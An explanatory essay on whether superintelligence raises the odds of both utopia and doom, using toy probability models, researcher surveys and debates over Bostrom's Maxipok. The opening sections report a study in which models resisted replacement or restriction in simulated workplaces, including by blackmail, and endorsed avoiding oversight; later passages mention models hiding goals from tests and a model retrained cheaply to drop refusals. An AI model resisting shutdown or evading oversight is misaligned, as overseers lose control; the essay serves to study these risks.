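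Nobody can test a takeover forecast in advance, but researchers can train copies of one model in different ways and compare their behaviour. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) did this in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, using constitutional AI. In this technique, a model answers a prompt, such as a question about how to steal a grandfather's wallet. A model then criticises the answer against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and rewrites it. The researchers train the model they are studying on the rewritten answers.

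The researchers compared three constitutions. The "virtuous" one drew on Aristotle's ethics and promoted honesty, justice, the pursuit of excellence, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. The "subordinate" one drew on Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave and promoted obedience to human authorities and acceptance of the goals they set. The third was generic and prescribed helpful and harmless behaviour. Most of the training experiments used Mistral-7B, a small language model, and the researchers repeated the main comparisons on two larger ones.

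They measured two kinds of danger. The first was that a very capable version might escape human control. They looked for signs of this by asking the models whether they would endorse 779 statements about topics such as acquiring power or avoiding oversight. The second was ordinary misuse, which they tested with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests covering weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Before any safety training, Mistral-7B gave unsafe responses to 96% of the harmful requests and risky answers to 64.7% of the statements.

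At every level of training, the virtuous models gave risky answers about power and control significantly more often than the others, and the subordinate models gave them least often by far. The subordinate models did worst on harmful requests, while the virtuous models were as safe as the generic ones. A model trained to obey is less likely to resist people, but also less likely to refuse to help with a crime.

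Del Pinal and colleagues then took a model that already had generic safety training and added increasing amounts of virtuous, subordinate or generic training. More virtuous training made its answers about power and control riskier. More subordinate training made them less risky but left the model easier to misuse. More generic training did not significantly change the answers about power and control. Because these models had the same starting point, training explains their differences much more convincingly than it would for models from different companies.

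Models may not act on the statements they endorse, so the researchers also put models based on the larger Qwen3.5-35B into simulated workplaces. In 50 scenarios, a user pressed the model to give up something such as computing power or the ability to act without approval. In another 240, the model read staff emails about plans to replace or restrict it, and could use various tools to respond. The virtuous models resisted significantly more than the subordinate ones.

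The paper's title overstates these results. The score for the email scenarios counts both blackmail and asking for a decision to be reconsidered as acting against the decision, though most people would find the request harmless. Autonomy is also an explicit value in the virtuous constitution, so it's not very surprising that a model trained on it seeks more autonomy. Del Pinal and colleagues say that a very capable virtuous AI might choose to let humanity flourish, but argue that the choice would no longer be entirely up to people.

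The results still make it hard to call either constitution safer overall. The subordinate one reduces the danger from the AI itself but increases the danger from whoever gives it orders. The researchers note that a person in authority might order it to make biological weapons. A forecast that counted only AI takeovers would make the subordinate model look safer because it would leave out the danger from people.

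### How much does good behaviour today prove?

These experiments show that methods change how current models behave. It's much less certain that the methods that work best now would prevent a catastrophe with superintelligence. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a first phase, already under way, in which AIs are too weak to pose major existential risks directly.

If a model causes no catastrophe because it isn't able to, its record reveals little about how well the company trained it. Some invented numbers show how little. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company's alignment training has worked or failed. If it has worked, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe is 99%. If it has failed but the model is weak, the chance is 98%. After a quiet year, the probability that the training worked is

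0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 50.3%

The probability that the training worked has barely moved from 50%. If the model were so capable that failed training would lead to catastrophe half the time, a quiet year would raise that probability to 66%, but getting this evidence would mean taking that risk.

Researchers can look for smaller signs of trouble before any catastrophe, as Del Pinal and colleagues did with their simulated offices. If a model resorts to blackmail in a test, that is important evidence even if the model could do little harm outside it. A clean result is good evidence only if a badly trained model would probably have failed the test, and this becomes less likely as models get better at recognising tests and hiding what they are doing. So a bad result can count heavily against a method, while a good result with today's models supports only a modest reduction in P(doom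 | m) for superintelligence.

### Estimates of a good outcome

There is much less evidence about utopia. Lifland has made one of the few attempts to estimate the chance of a very good outcome separately for each method. The estimates for a "great future", which may not mean exactly the same as utopia, range from 10% for a race to 42% for Plan A. If these estimates are right, the method matters about as much for the best outcomes as for the worst.

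If a great future requires avoiding a misaligned takeover, its probability is the chance of avoiding a takeover multiplied by the chance that a future without one is great. Under Plan D, there is a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover and a 10% chance of a great future, so 40% of futures without a takeover are great. Under Plan A, the chances are 72% and 42%, so the proportion is about 58%. If Plan A only made a takeover less likely, the chance of a great future would rise from 10% to about 29%. The other 13 points of Plan A's 42% come from better outcomes when no takeover happens. One possible reason is that Plan A spreads AI among many companies and countries, whereas a race could leave a few people in charge of it.

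The chance of neither a misaligned takeover nor a great future doubles from 15% under Plan D to 30% under Plan A. That category could include a comfortable but disappointing world as well as a harsh dictatorship.

No experiment measures any of this. Researchers can count how often a model seeks power or helps with a crime, but these counts don't measure how good life would be in a world that the model helped to run. Del Pinal and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if AIs can have well-being, training them to be subordinate would make people safer but give the AIs worse lives. Whether such a world could be a utopia would depend partly on whether AIs count among the "nearly everyone" whose lives have to be better.

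## Do utopia and doom come from the same variance?

In Lifland's estimates, a better plan makes a great future more likely and a takeover less likely. This fits poorly with the idea that the chances of utopia and doom always rise and fall together. But all the plans Lifland compared eventually lead to superintelligence, so the estimates don't show whether building it makes both extremes more likely than never building it would. A small model helps separate the effect of choosing a better plan from the effect of building superintelligence at all.

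### Spread and average

Suppose a single number, V, measures how good the long-run future is, with anything above +3 counting as utopia and anything below −3 as doom. Suppose also that V follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that roughly describes adult heights. The mean and standard deviation determine the whole curve. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures spread in the same units as V.

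| Mean | Standard deviation | Utopia | Middle outcome | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.13% | 99.7% | 0.13% |
| 0 | 2 | 6.7% | 86.6% | 6.7% |
| +1 | 2 | 15.9% | 81.9% | 2.3% |
| −1 | 2 | 2.3% | 81.9% | 15.9% |

Doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 makes each extreme about 50 times as likely, because the fixed thresholds are now 1.5 standard deviations from the mean instead of 3. This is the simplest form of the shared-variance claim, since one change makes both extremes more likely by the same factor.

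The third row adds a better average. Both extremes are still more likely than in the first row, so someone comparing only those two rows might think that only the spread had changed. Compared with the second row, utopia is more than twice as likely and doom is about two-thirds less likely. Both claims in this debate are true if the decision to build superintelligence doubles the spread and the choice of method changes the average.

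A good enough method could cancel the added danger. With a standard deviation of 2, the mean would have to reach +3 to bring the chance of doom back down to 0.13%, and the chance of utopia would then be 50%. This is mathematically possible, but such a method may not exist.

The model is also biased toward the shared-variance claim because it uses a normal curve, which widens equally on both sides. If the mean lies midway between the thresholds, widening the curve makes both tails larger. With other distributions, one tail can change without the other. For example, if developers could reliably stop any project that was going badly before it did lasting harm, they would remove the lower tail without changing the upper one. Anyone who claims that utopia and doom come from the same variance therefore has to explain what widens the distribution and give a reason to think that it acts on both sides.

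### Capability as a multiplier

The simplest account is that capability multiplies whatever direction people or AIs give it:

V = C × A

C is how capable the AI is. A stands for aim, which is positive if the AI's power goes towards a good future and negative if it goes towards a bad one. Aim differs from alignment, since a dictator's perfectly obedient AI could have a negative A. For a fixed level of capability,

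Var(V) = C² × Var(A)

so doubling capability doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. If A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, going from C = 1 to C = 2 produces exactly the first two rows of the table.

Capability multiplies the average too. Suppose aims are somewhat more likely to be good than bad, so that A has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. At C = 1, the chance of utopia is 0.62% and the chance of doom is 0.023%. At C = 2, they are 15.9% and 2.3%, as in the third row. Utopia has become about 26 times as likely and doom nearly 100 times as likely. Utopia remains more likely than doom, but the ratio has fallen from about 27 to 1 to about 7 to 1. If capability keeps growing, the chances approach 69% and 31%, the chances that A is positive and negative.

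These results don't depend much on the normal curve. V is above 3 whenever A is above 3/C, so as C grows, a weaker push in a good direction is enough for utopia, and a weaker push in a bad direction is enough for doom. Whatever the distribution of A, more capability can't make either extreme less likely. This assumes that A can be negative and that its distribution stays the same as C grows.

How AI is built matters most for the first assumption. If developers had a method that ruled out negative aims, extra capability would raise the chance of utopia while the chance of doom stayed at zero. Nobody has such a method, but one that only made negative aims rarer would still lower the maximum chance of doom, which is 31% in the example.

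The second assumption could fail in either direction. A more capable AI may better understand what people want, or it may be better at hiding goals they wouldn't like, which is one of Kokotajlo's worries. Improving the aim can also speed up progress in capability. In his postscript to *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This technique made ChatGPT much politer than earlier chatbots, which helped make it hugely popular, and its success helped start a race towards superintelligence.

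The model can represent this. Suppose safety research raises the mean of A from 0.5 to 1. If capability stays at C = 1, the chance of doom falls from 0.023% to 0.003%. But if the research also makes AI so popular that capability doubles, the chance of doom rises to 0.62%, about 27 times its starting value, and the chance of utopia rises from 0.62% to 31%. Nielsen fears something like this, and believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or a similarly bad outcome more likely.

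Whether that is fair depends on what would have happened otherwise. If capability was going to double anyway, the chance of doom would have been 2.3% without the safety research, so the research deserves credit for cutting that chance by almost three-quarters. People who disagree about the value of alignment work at AI companies may agree about its effect on A but disagree about how much it speeds up C.

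### Knowledge that serves good and ill

The multiplier assumes that the same capability can do both good and harm. Nielsen's reason is that a deep understanding of nature is "dual use", meaning it has both beneficial and destructive applications. Quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology and medicine, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen argues that people couldn't have had the benefits without the weapons.

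Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, draws this as two curves that diverge as knowledge grows, one for the power of an ordinary person or small group to improve the world and one for their power to damage it. The idea is much older than the current debate about AI. Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and dangerous techniques can never be separated, because the dangerous ones are themselves useful or closely related to useful ones.

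Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had a destructive aim but low capability. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian whom Nielsen cites, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. A similar group might do far more damage if a superintelligence helped it design and release a virus, and the skills needed for that overlap heavily with those for designing vaccines.

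An AI company can train its system to refuse such requests. But the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to give far more help with making biological agents that could cause a pandemic. Refusals therefore offer much less protection once people can modify the model.

The dual-use argument shows that knowledge adds to both kinds of power, but not in what proportion. In *How to be a wise optimist*, Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a cheap, simple procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is such a recipe depends partly on its surroundings. A germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. It also depends on the order of discoveries, since long-range nuclear missiles are less dangerous if an effective missile shield comes first. Developers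 who used AI to build defences before releasing more dangerous abilities could therefore end up with the same knowledge and a smaller risk.

Nielsen thinks there may also be recipes so hard to defend against, in any order, that the only protection is not to pursue the science behind them. Mirror bacteria may be an example. These would be artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Some researchers who had been working towards mirror life published a warning and abandoned the work, but continued with the rest of biology. This suggests that at least some harmful research can be told from useful research in advance, so von Neumann's claim that the two can "never" be separated looks too strong. But mirror life was an unusually easy case, because nobody had yet built it and few people stood to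 lose much by stopping.

History gives some support to the more hopeful view that aims improve as capability grows. Nielsen grants that for every technology like asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He also imagines asking people in 5,000 BCE to picture a world where each person had 1,000 times as much destructive power. They would have expected ruin, but people went on to develop the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen answers that it would be foolish to assume governance will improve fast enough this time, which is an argument about pace, and pace is part of how AI is built.

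The two kinds of power may also grow at different rates, so utopia and doom could have a common cause without being equally likely. Nielsen notes that simple offensive technologies can be very difficult to defend against. If each unit of capability did twice as much harm when aimed badly as it did good when aimed well, the chance of doom in the earlier example would rise from 2.3% to 10.6%, while the chance of utopia would stay at 15.9%.

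### Making the result last

Utopia and doom both have to last, and this requires a further cause, because ups and downs tend to average out over time. Suppose that each century turns out well or badly independently of the others, and that the value of each follows the normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A single century then has a 6.7% chance of scoring above +3. But the standard deviation of the average over 16 centuries is

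2 / √16 = 0.5

so the thresholds lie six standard deviations away, and the chance that the whole period averages above +3 is about one in a billion. The same goes for an average below −3.

If the first century's result becomes permanent, which is called lock-in, the average over 16 centuries equals that result, and each extreme keeps its 6.7% chance. Superintelligence might cause lock-in, because a government with tireless, obedient AI police would have little to fear from a revolt, and a ruler could leave instructions for AIs to follow after the ruler's death. The same technology could also protect a good constitution from every future coup.

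So lock-in can raise the chance of both utopia and doom, but it affects them differently. Extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it. A good society might also last without enforcement, because each generation likes it and chooses to keep it, while a hated dictatorship would have a harder time. Refusing to build tools for permanent control would probably reduce the chance of permanent tyranny more than the chance of utopia, but the risk of extinction would remain.

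### The variance of the three options

The invented example with three options, which are building no superintelligence, building it hurriedly and building it carefully, makes it possible to calculate what happens to the variance. Score utopia as +1, a middle outcome as 0 and doom as −1. The mean is then P(utopia) − P(doom), and

Var(V) = P(utopia) + P(doom) − (P(utopia) − P(doom))²

For careful building, with a 60% chance of utopia and a 15% chance of doom, this is 0.60 + 0.15 − 0.45² = 0.55.

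| Option | Utopia | Doom | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 1% | 5% | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Hurried building | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Careful building | 60% | 15% | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Building superintelligence, whether hurriedly or carefully, raises the chances of both utopia and doom and increases the variance roughly tenfold, so the shared-variance claim holds for the decision to build. But switching from hurried to careful building makes utopia more likely, doom less likely and the variance smaller. The chance of doom falls by 25 percentage points, while the chance of utopia rises by 20 and the chance of middle outcomes by 5. If the chances of utopia and doom always rose and fell together, making doom less likely would also have made utopia less likely.

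In these scores, doom is as bad as utopia is good, which many people would dispute. If doom counted as −10, the variances would be about 4.8, 27.4 and 14.8, and the options would stay in the same order.

Variance alone is a poor measure of danger. If the chances for careful building were reversed, with 15% for utopia and 60% for doom, the variance would still be 0.55. A method certain to end in doom would have a variance of zero. Variance also describes extremes rather than causing them. Billionaires increase a country's variance of wealth, but things like inheritance and markets explain why there are billionaires. For AI, the causes to examine are capability, aim and lock-in.

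A forecaster who doesn't know which method people will use faces some extra variance. With a weight of 0.7 on hurried building and 0.3 on careful building, the total variance is 0.77. The average variance within the two methods accounts for 0.72 of that, and the difference between their means accounts for only 0.04 (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). So the choice of method explains about 6% of the variance, even though it changes the chance of doom by 25 percentage points. The rest comes from not knowing how things will turn out under either method.

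### What AI researchers have expected

Invented numbers can illustrate a claim but can't support it. Surveys of AI researchers at least record what people who know the technology expect. Four surveys have asked them to imagine that machines at or above human level exist, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* covers the 2016 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) covers the 2019 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

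The middle columns below give the median answers. The last two columns show which normal curve, with the same thresholds of +3 and −3, would produce those answers.

| Survey | Extremely good | Extremely bad | Mean of curve | Standard deviation of curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 5% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 2019 | 20% | 2% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 5% | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The medians for the two extreme outcomes did not rise and fall together. Between 2016 and 2022, the median for an extremely good outcome halved, while the median for an extremely bad one ended where it began. Between 2019 and 2022, the extremely good median fell and the extremely bad one rose. On the fitted curves, this is a fall in the mean with no visible change in the spread.

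The curves are only an illustration, since the medians for two outcomes may come from different people. The questions also differed slightly. Most people in the 2019 survey considered machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. The other surveys were about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which might reasonably seem more dangerous.

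The 2023 survey is the largest, with 2,704 answers to this question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 64% gave some chance to both extremes. It also reports that 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome, and 48.4% of those who thought good outcomes more likely gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one.

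Optimists were much less likely than other respondents to give at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. They made up 68.3% of the respondents, and 48% of them gave it that chance, so the overall figure of 57.8% implies that about 78% of everyone else did. These figures are often read as showing that optimists and pessimists expect much the same thing, but they show that researchers differ about which way the future is likely to go as well as about how extreme it could be.

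All these surveys predate three years of rapid progress, and the combined forecast in 2023 did not reach an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task until 2047. There is a newer wave. Katja Grace, who led the 2022 and 2023 surveys, told AlexChalk that results from 2024 "should be out soon", according to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Those results don't seem to have appeared, and researchers were still using the 2023 figures for comparison in November 2026.

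*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, researchers were asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and about 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The questions are too different for a precise comparison, and researchers' preferences about pace don't show how likely they think utopia or doom is.

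There are also doubts about who answered and how well they can forecast. Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concerns that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. The researchers who ran the survey found that most groups had responded at similar rates, which is better evidence against bias in traits like seniority than against bias in opinions. They also warned that AI experts have no special skill at forecasting. Groups chosen differently give very different answers. In a forecasting exercise described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of participants gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 38% of the researchers in 2023 who gave it at least 10%. Epoch AI, deliberately oversimplifying, described those participants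 as junior AI professionals of a kind common among people who work on AI safety.

### Why correlated beliefs don't prove a common cause

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. This is a little surprising, because each person's answers had to add up to 100%, so a high number for one outcome leaves less for the others. Very different beliefs can produce this pattern, so it doesn't establish that the extremes have a common cause. The three invented respondents below illustrate this, with their answers in percentages.

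| Respondent | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no idea what will happen | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Thinks superintelligence leads to extremes | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| Expects a mixed result | 10 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 5 |

All three are among the 64% who gave both extremes some chance, and all three gave each at least 5%. Only the second gave an answer that suggests belief in a common cause.

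Even a strong correlation between many people's estimates of utopia and doom would mainly reflect what they disagree about. In one hypothetical group, everyone accepts that capability (C) multiplies aim (A) and thinks A has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, but they disagree about capability. Those who expect C = 1 put utopia at 0.62% and doom at 0.023%, while those who expect C = 2 put them at 15.9% and 2.3%, so the two estimates rise together. In a second group, everyone also accepts that capability multiplies aim and expects C = 2, but half think A has a mean of 0.5 and half think it has a mean of −0.5, with the same standard deviation as before. The first half put utopia at 15.9% and doom at 2.3%, and the second half reverse those numbers, so people who expect more utopia expect less doom. Everyone in both groups believes in the same common cause, so the sign of the correlation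 doesn't show whether utopia and doom come from the same variance.

People's beliefs can also be correlated because they have read the same things. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the 2023 survey's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. These answers shouldn't be treated as 241 independent estimates because, as Kauk points out, the models probably reflect their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. The models mentioned experts, researchers, surveys or the like in 18% of their explanations.

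People are less uniform, but what they have heard affects their answers too. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70% in an hour. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The speaker argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the organisers didn't ask about utopia. But a talk that convinced people AI could become enormously powerful might well raise their estimates of both utopia and doom. Their answers would then be correlated whether or not the talk was right.

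### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

A more direct test of the shared-variance claim is to ask the same people what they expect if AI becomes very capable and what they expect if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute has been doing this since June 2025 with a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Panel members compare a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, with a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

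For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimates were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The next round of questions was about benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that rapid progress could mean over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate, and a ten-year increase in life expectancy. So experts on one panel expect faster AI progress to bring both much larger benefits and a much larger risk of catastrophe. This is better evidence for a common cause than the surveys of researchers, because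 the forecasters had to say what difference faster progress would make.

It is still evidence about opinions, and neither forecast concerns the true extremes. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would be far worse than anything in living memory, but civilisation could recover. Ten more years of life would be wonderful but nowhere near utopia, especially if they came "without happiness".

The comparison also mixes capability with speed. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because society and governments have less time to adapt. If that is the main reason for the fivefold difference, the same capabilities might be much less dangerous in 2060 than in 2030. The forecasts would then support the method claim at least as much as the shared-variance claim.

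They do count against the hope that very capable AI would make the world safer overall by protecting it from other dangers. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the risk from AI at 2% and attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of around 7%. That figure is rough because medians don't combine exactly, but rapid progress seems to double the overall risk.

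The difference between spread and average is clearest in the forecasts about democracy. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Some of the more worried forecasters argued that rapid progress widens the range of political outcomes and adds more probability to the undemocratic ones. On the normal curve, that means a larger standard deviation and a lower mean. With a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of −1, the chance of doom is 15.9% and the chance of utopia is 2.3%. A forecaster who expected the same wider range, but thought governments would use AI well, would put the mean at +1 and get a 2.3% chance of doom and a 15.9% chance of utopia.

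## Are futures with superintelligence all or nothing?

A normal curve has one peak, so it usually gives middle outcomes most of the probability. On the all-or-nothing view, the distribution has two peaks, one at doom and one at utopia. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes this view as common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, humanity permanently loses power if alignment fails, and if it succeeds, people use the aligned AI to solve all their other problems.

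The shape of the distribution matters because without a middle

P(utopia) = 1 − P(doom)

so a decision-maker only has to make doom as unlikely as possible. With a wide middle, a method can make both extremes less likely, so reducing the chance of doom may cost some chance of utopia. Suppose a government can choose between the careful building of the earlier example and a more restrictive method. The percentages are again invented.

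| Method | Utopia | Middle outcome | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful building | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Restrictive building | 30 | 60 | 10 |

A government that considered only the chance of doom would choose the restrictive method, but one that also considered the value of the other outcomes might choose careful building. If utopia is worth 1, doom is worth 0 and a middle outcome is worth m, careful building has an expected value of 0.60 + 0.25m and restrictive building has an expected value of 0.30 + 0.60m. The restrictive method is better only if m is above about 0.86, so a middle outcome would have to be nearly as good as utopia.

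Some people doubt that superintelligence could lead to a future between utopia and doom, because it would change so much. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that only two futures are plausible: either AI progress slows down, or superintelligence makes the world radically weird, with digital minds and structures built around stars. On this account, it is implausible that factory farming would continue after transformative AI arrives. That may be right, but a very strange future could still be mediocre.

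### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb that fits the all-or-nothing view. He called it Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The term is somewhat broader than doom because it also covers a human dictatorship that rules the world forever and wastes nearly all of that potential.

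Under Maxipok, all futures above a single threshold count as equally good. That makes sense if they are about equally good, or if nobody can influence which of them comes about. Otherwise the rule leaves out important differences in value that people could influence. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses "existential eucatastrophes", events as good as existential catastrophes are bad. If futures fell into only two clusters, such an event would have to make catastrophe much less likely, and Maxipok would already favour it. If there are also futures in between, the event might instead turn an acceptable future into a near-best one, which would not count as an improvement under Maxipok.

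In a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, Bostrom wrote that existential risk is a more useful concept if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories" than if they vary continuously. He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) state the all-or-nothing view precisely and argue against it. The view, which they call Dichotomy, is about how much difference intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. It holds that the distribution of this difference over possible futures is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take", with one cluster near zero, another at some high value and little in between.

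Because of the final clause, Dichotomy is false if people could move the future into the gap, even if it now looks like a choice between two clusters. Getting from Dichotomy to Maxipok takes two further assumptions, which MacAskill and Assadi accept. People must be able to change the chance of landing in the bad cluster, and differences within a cluster must be small compared with the distance between the clusters.

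### Survival and quality

To compare Maxipok with its alternatives, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. Call the action x, and let b be a baseline in which people waste the time or money that x would have used. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. If a catastrophe counts as zero, x has an expected value of PxKx and the baseline has one of PbKb. Subtracting and adding PxKb gives

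change in EV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving future better. If Dichotomy is true, Kx and Kb are nearly equal whatever people do, so the second term is close to zero and survival is nearly all that matters.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also make authoritarian control permanent and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If Kb is 1, then

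change in EV = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, although that choice makes the future about 4% worse in expectation. The government would be worth having only if the risk it removed were above 5%. The numbers are made up, and an actual world government might also reduce other risks, such as nuclear war. The example shows that following Maxipok can lead to the wrong choice, but not how often it does.

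Lifland's estimates for the *AI 2040* plans can be divided in the same way. If only great futures count, the second term accounts for about 13 of the 32 percentage points that an international slowdown gains over a race. Someone who firmly believes in two clusters might reply that some of those 13 points come from preventing permanent human dictatorships, which are also existential catastrophes.

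The formula also helps explain why people with different p(doom)s disagree about Maxipok. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, halving that chance would make the future 5.5 times as valuable in expectation. For someone who puts it at 2%, halving it would add only about 1%, so a modest improvement in quality would do more good.

### Would good civilisations converge?

MacAskill and Assadi examine three possible reasons to accept Dichotomy. One is Bostrom's idea that good civilisations approach the best path. Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would end up achieving 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

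They reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might work out what is morally best and not care, or might suspect that moral arguments would be persuasive and avoid ever hearing them. Less extreme societies could also go wrong because of mistaken beliefs, selfishness or earlier decisions they can no longer reverse.

A more interesting argument for convergence is that as people get richer, they soon run out of things they badly want for themselves, but there is always more good to do. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 100 × ln(x) + y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on doing good. An extra unit of x adds about 100/x and an extra unit of y adds 1, so once x reaches 100, they get more satisfaction from spending the rest on doing good. With 200 units to spend, they would give away half. With a million, they would give away 99.99%.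 If AI makes everyone extremely rich, most resources might therefore go to doing good even if people's moral motives are weak.

This is a good argument that ordinary selfishness would matter less, but some selfish desires have no such limit. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as they can. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, and no amount of wealth could satisfy them all. Moral motives can also be misguided. MacAskill and Assadi imagine people spending their vast wealth on endless temples to a favourite god.

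In a comment on the paper's summary, *Against Maxipok*, a reader suggests that moral motives might converge anyway. People who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, could pool their information and reach similar conclusions. The reader points out that this wouldn't work for people with fixed causes, since someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows may agree on all the facts and still have different goals. Even people who want to do whatever is right may start from assumptions so different that they still disagree after sharing evidence. If they did agree, it could be on something false, which would still put the surviving futures in one cluster, but perhaps one of low value.

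### Does value have an upper limit?

Near-best futures might also be common because they are easy to reach. *Is Eutopia the Default Outcome*, from Forethought (the research organisation that published MacAskill and Assadi's paper), compares reaching one to a ship's search for an island. Convergence would be like good navigation, while an upper limit on value would make the island very large.

MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" to make the idea of a large island plausible. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Collaboration has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. Most people would not give up a guarantee of this world for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that common-sense utopia has a large share of the value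 of the best possible future.

One way to express this is to put total well-being through a function that levels off:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here each v is one individual's well-being, and f always rises but never exceeds a maximum. A standard example is the hyperbolic tangent, whose maximum is 1. With this function, if total well-being is 2 units, V is 0.96. Ten times as much well-being adds only another 0.04, so a pleasant civilisation on one planet could be almost as valuable as one that filled the galaxy.

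For this to support Dichotomy, the limit has to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already, because otherwise saving the long-term future would add little.

The formula also makes the value of saving humanity depend on things that seem irrelevant, such as how happy the ancient Egyptians were or how many aliens live in distant galaxies. If there are very many aliens, people on Earth can change total well-being by only a tiny proportion. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so ten times as much well-being on Earth adds roughly ten times as much value. The good futures open to humanity then again differ greatly in value relative to one another, even though value has an upper limit.

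A limit on how good the future can be doesn't imply a limit on how bad it can be. A world of extreme suffering seems about ten times as bad with ten times as many victims, so futures worse than extinction could form a long tail instead of a cluster.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

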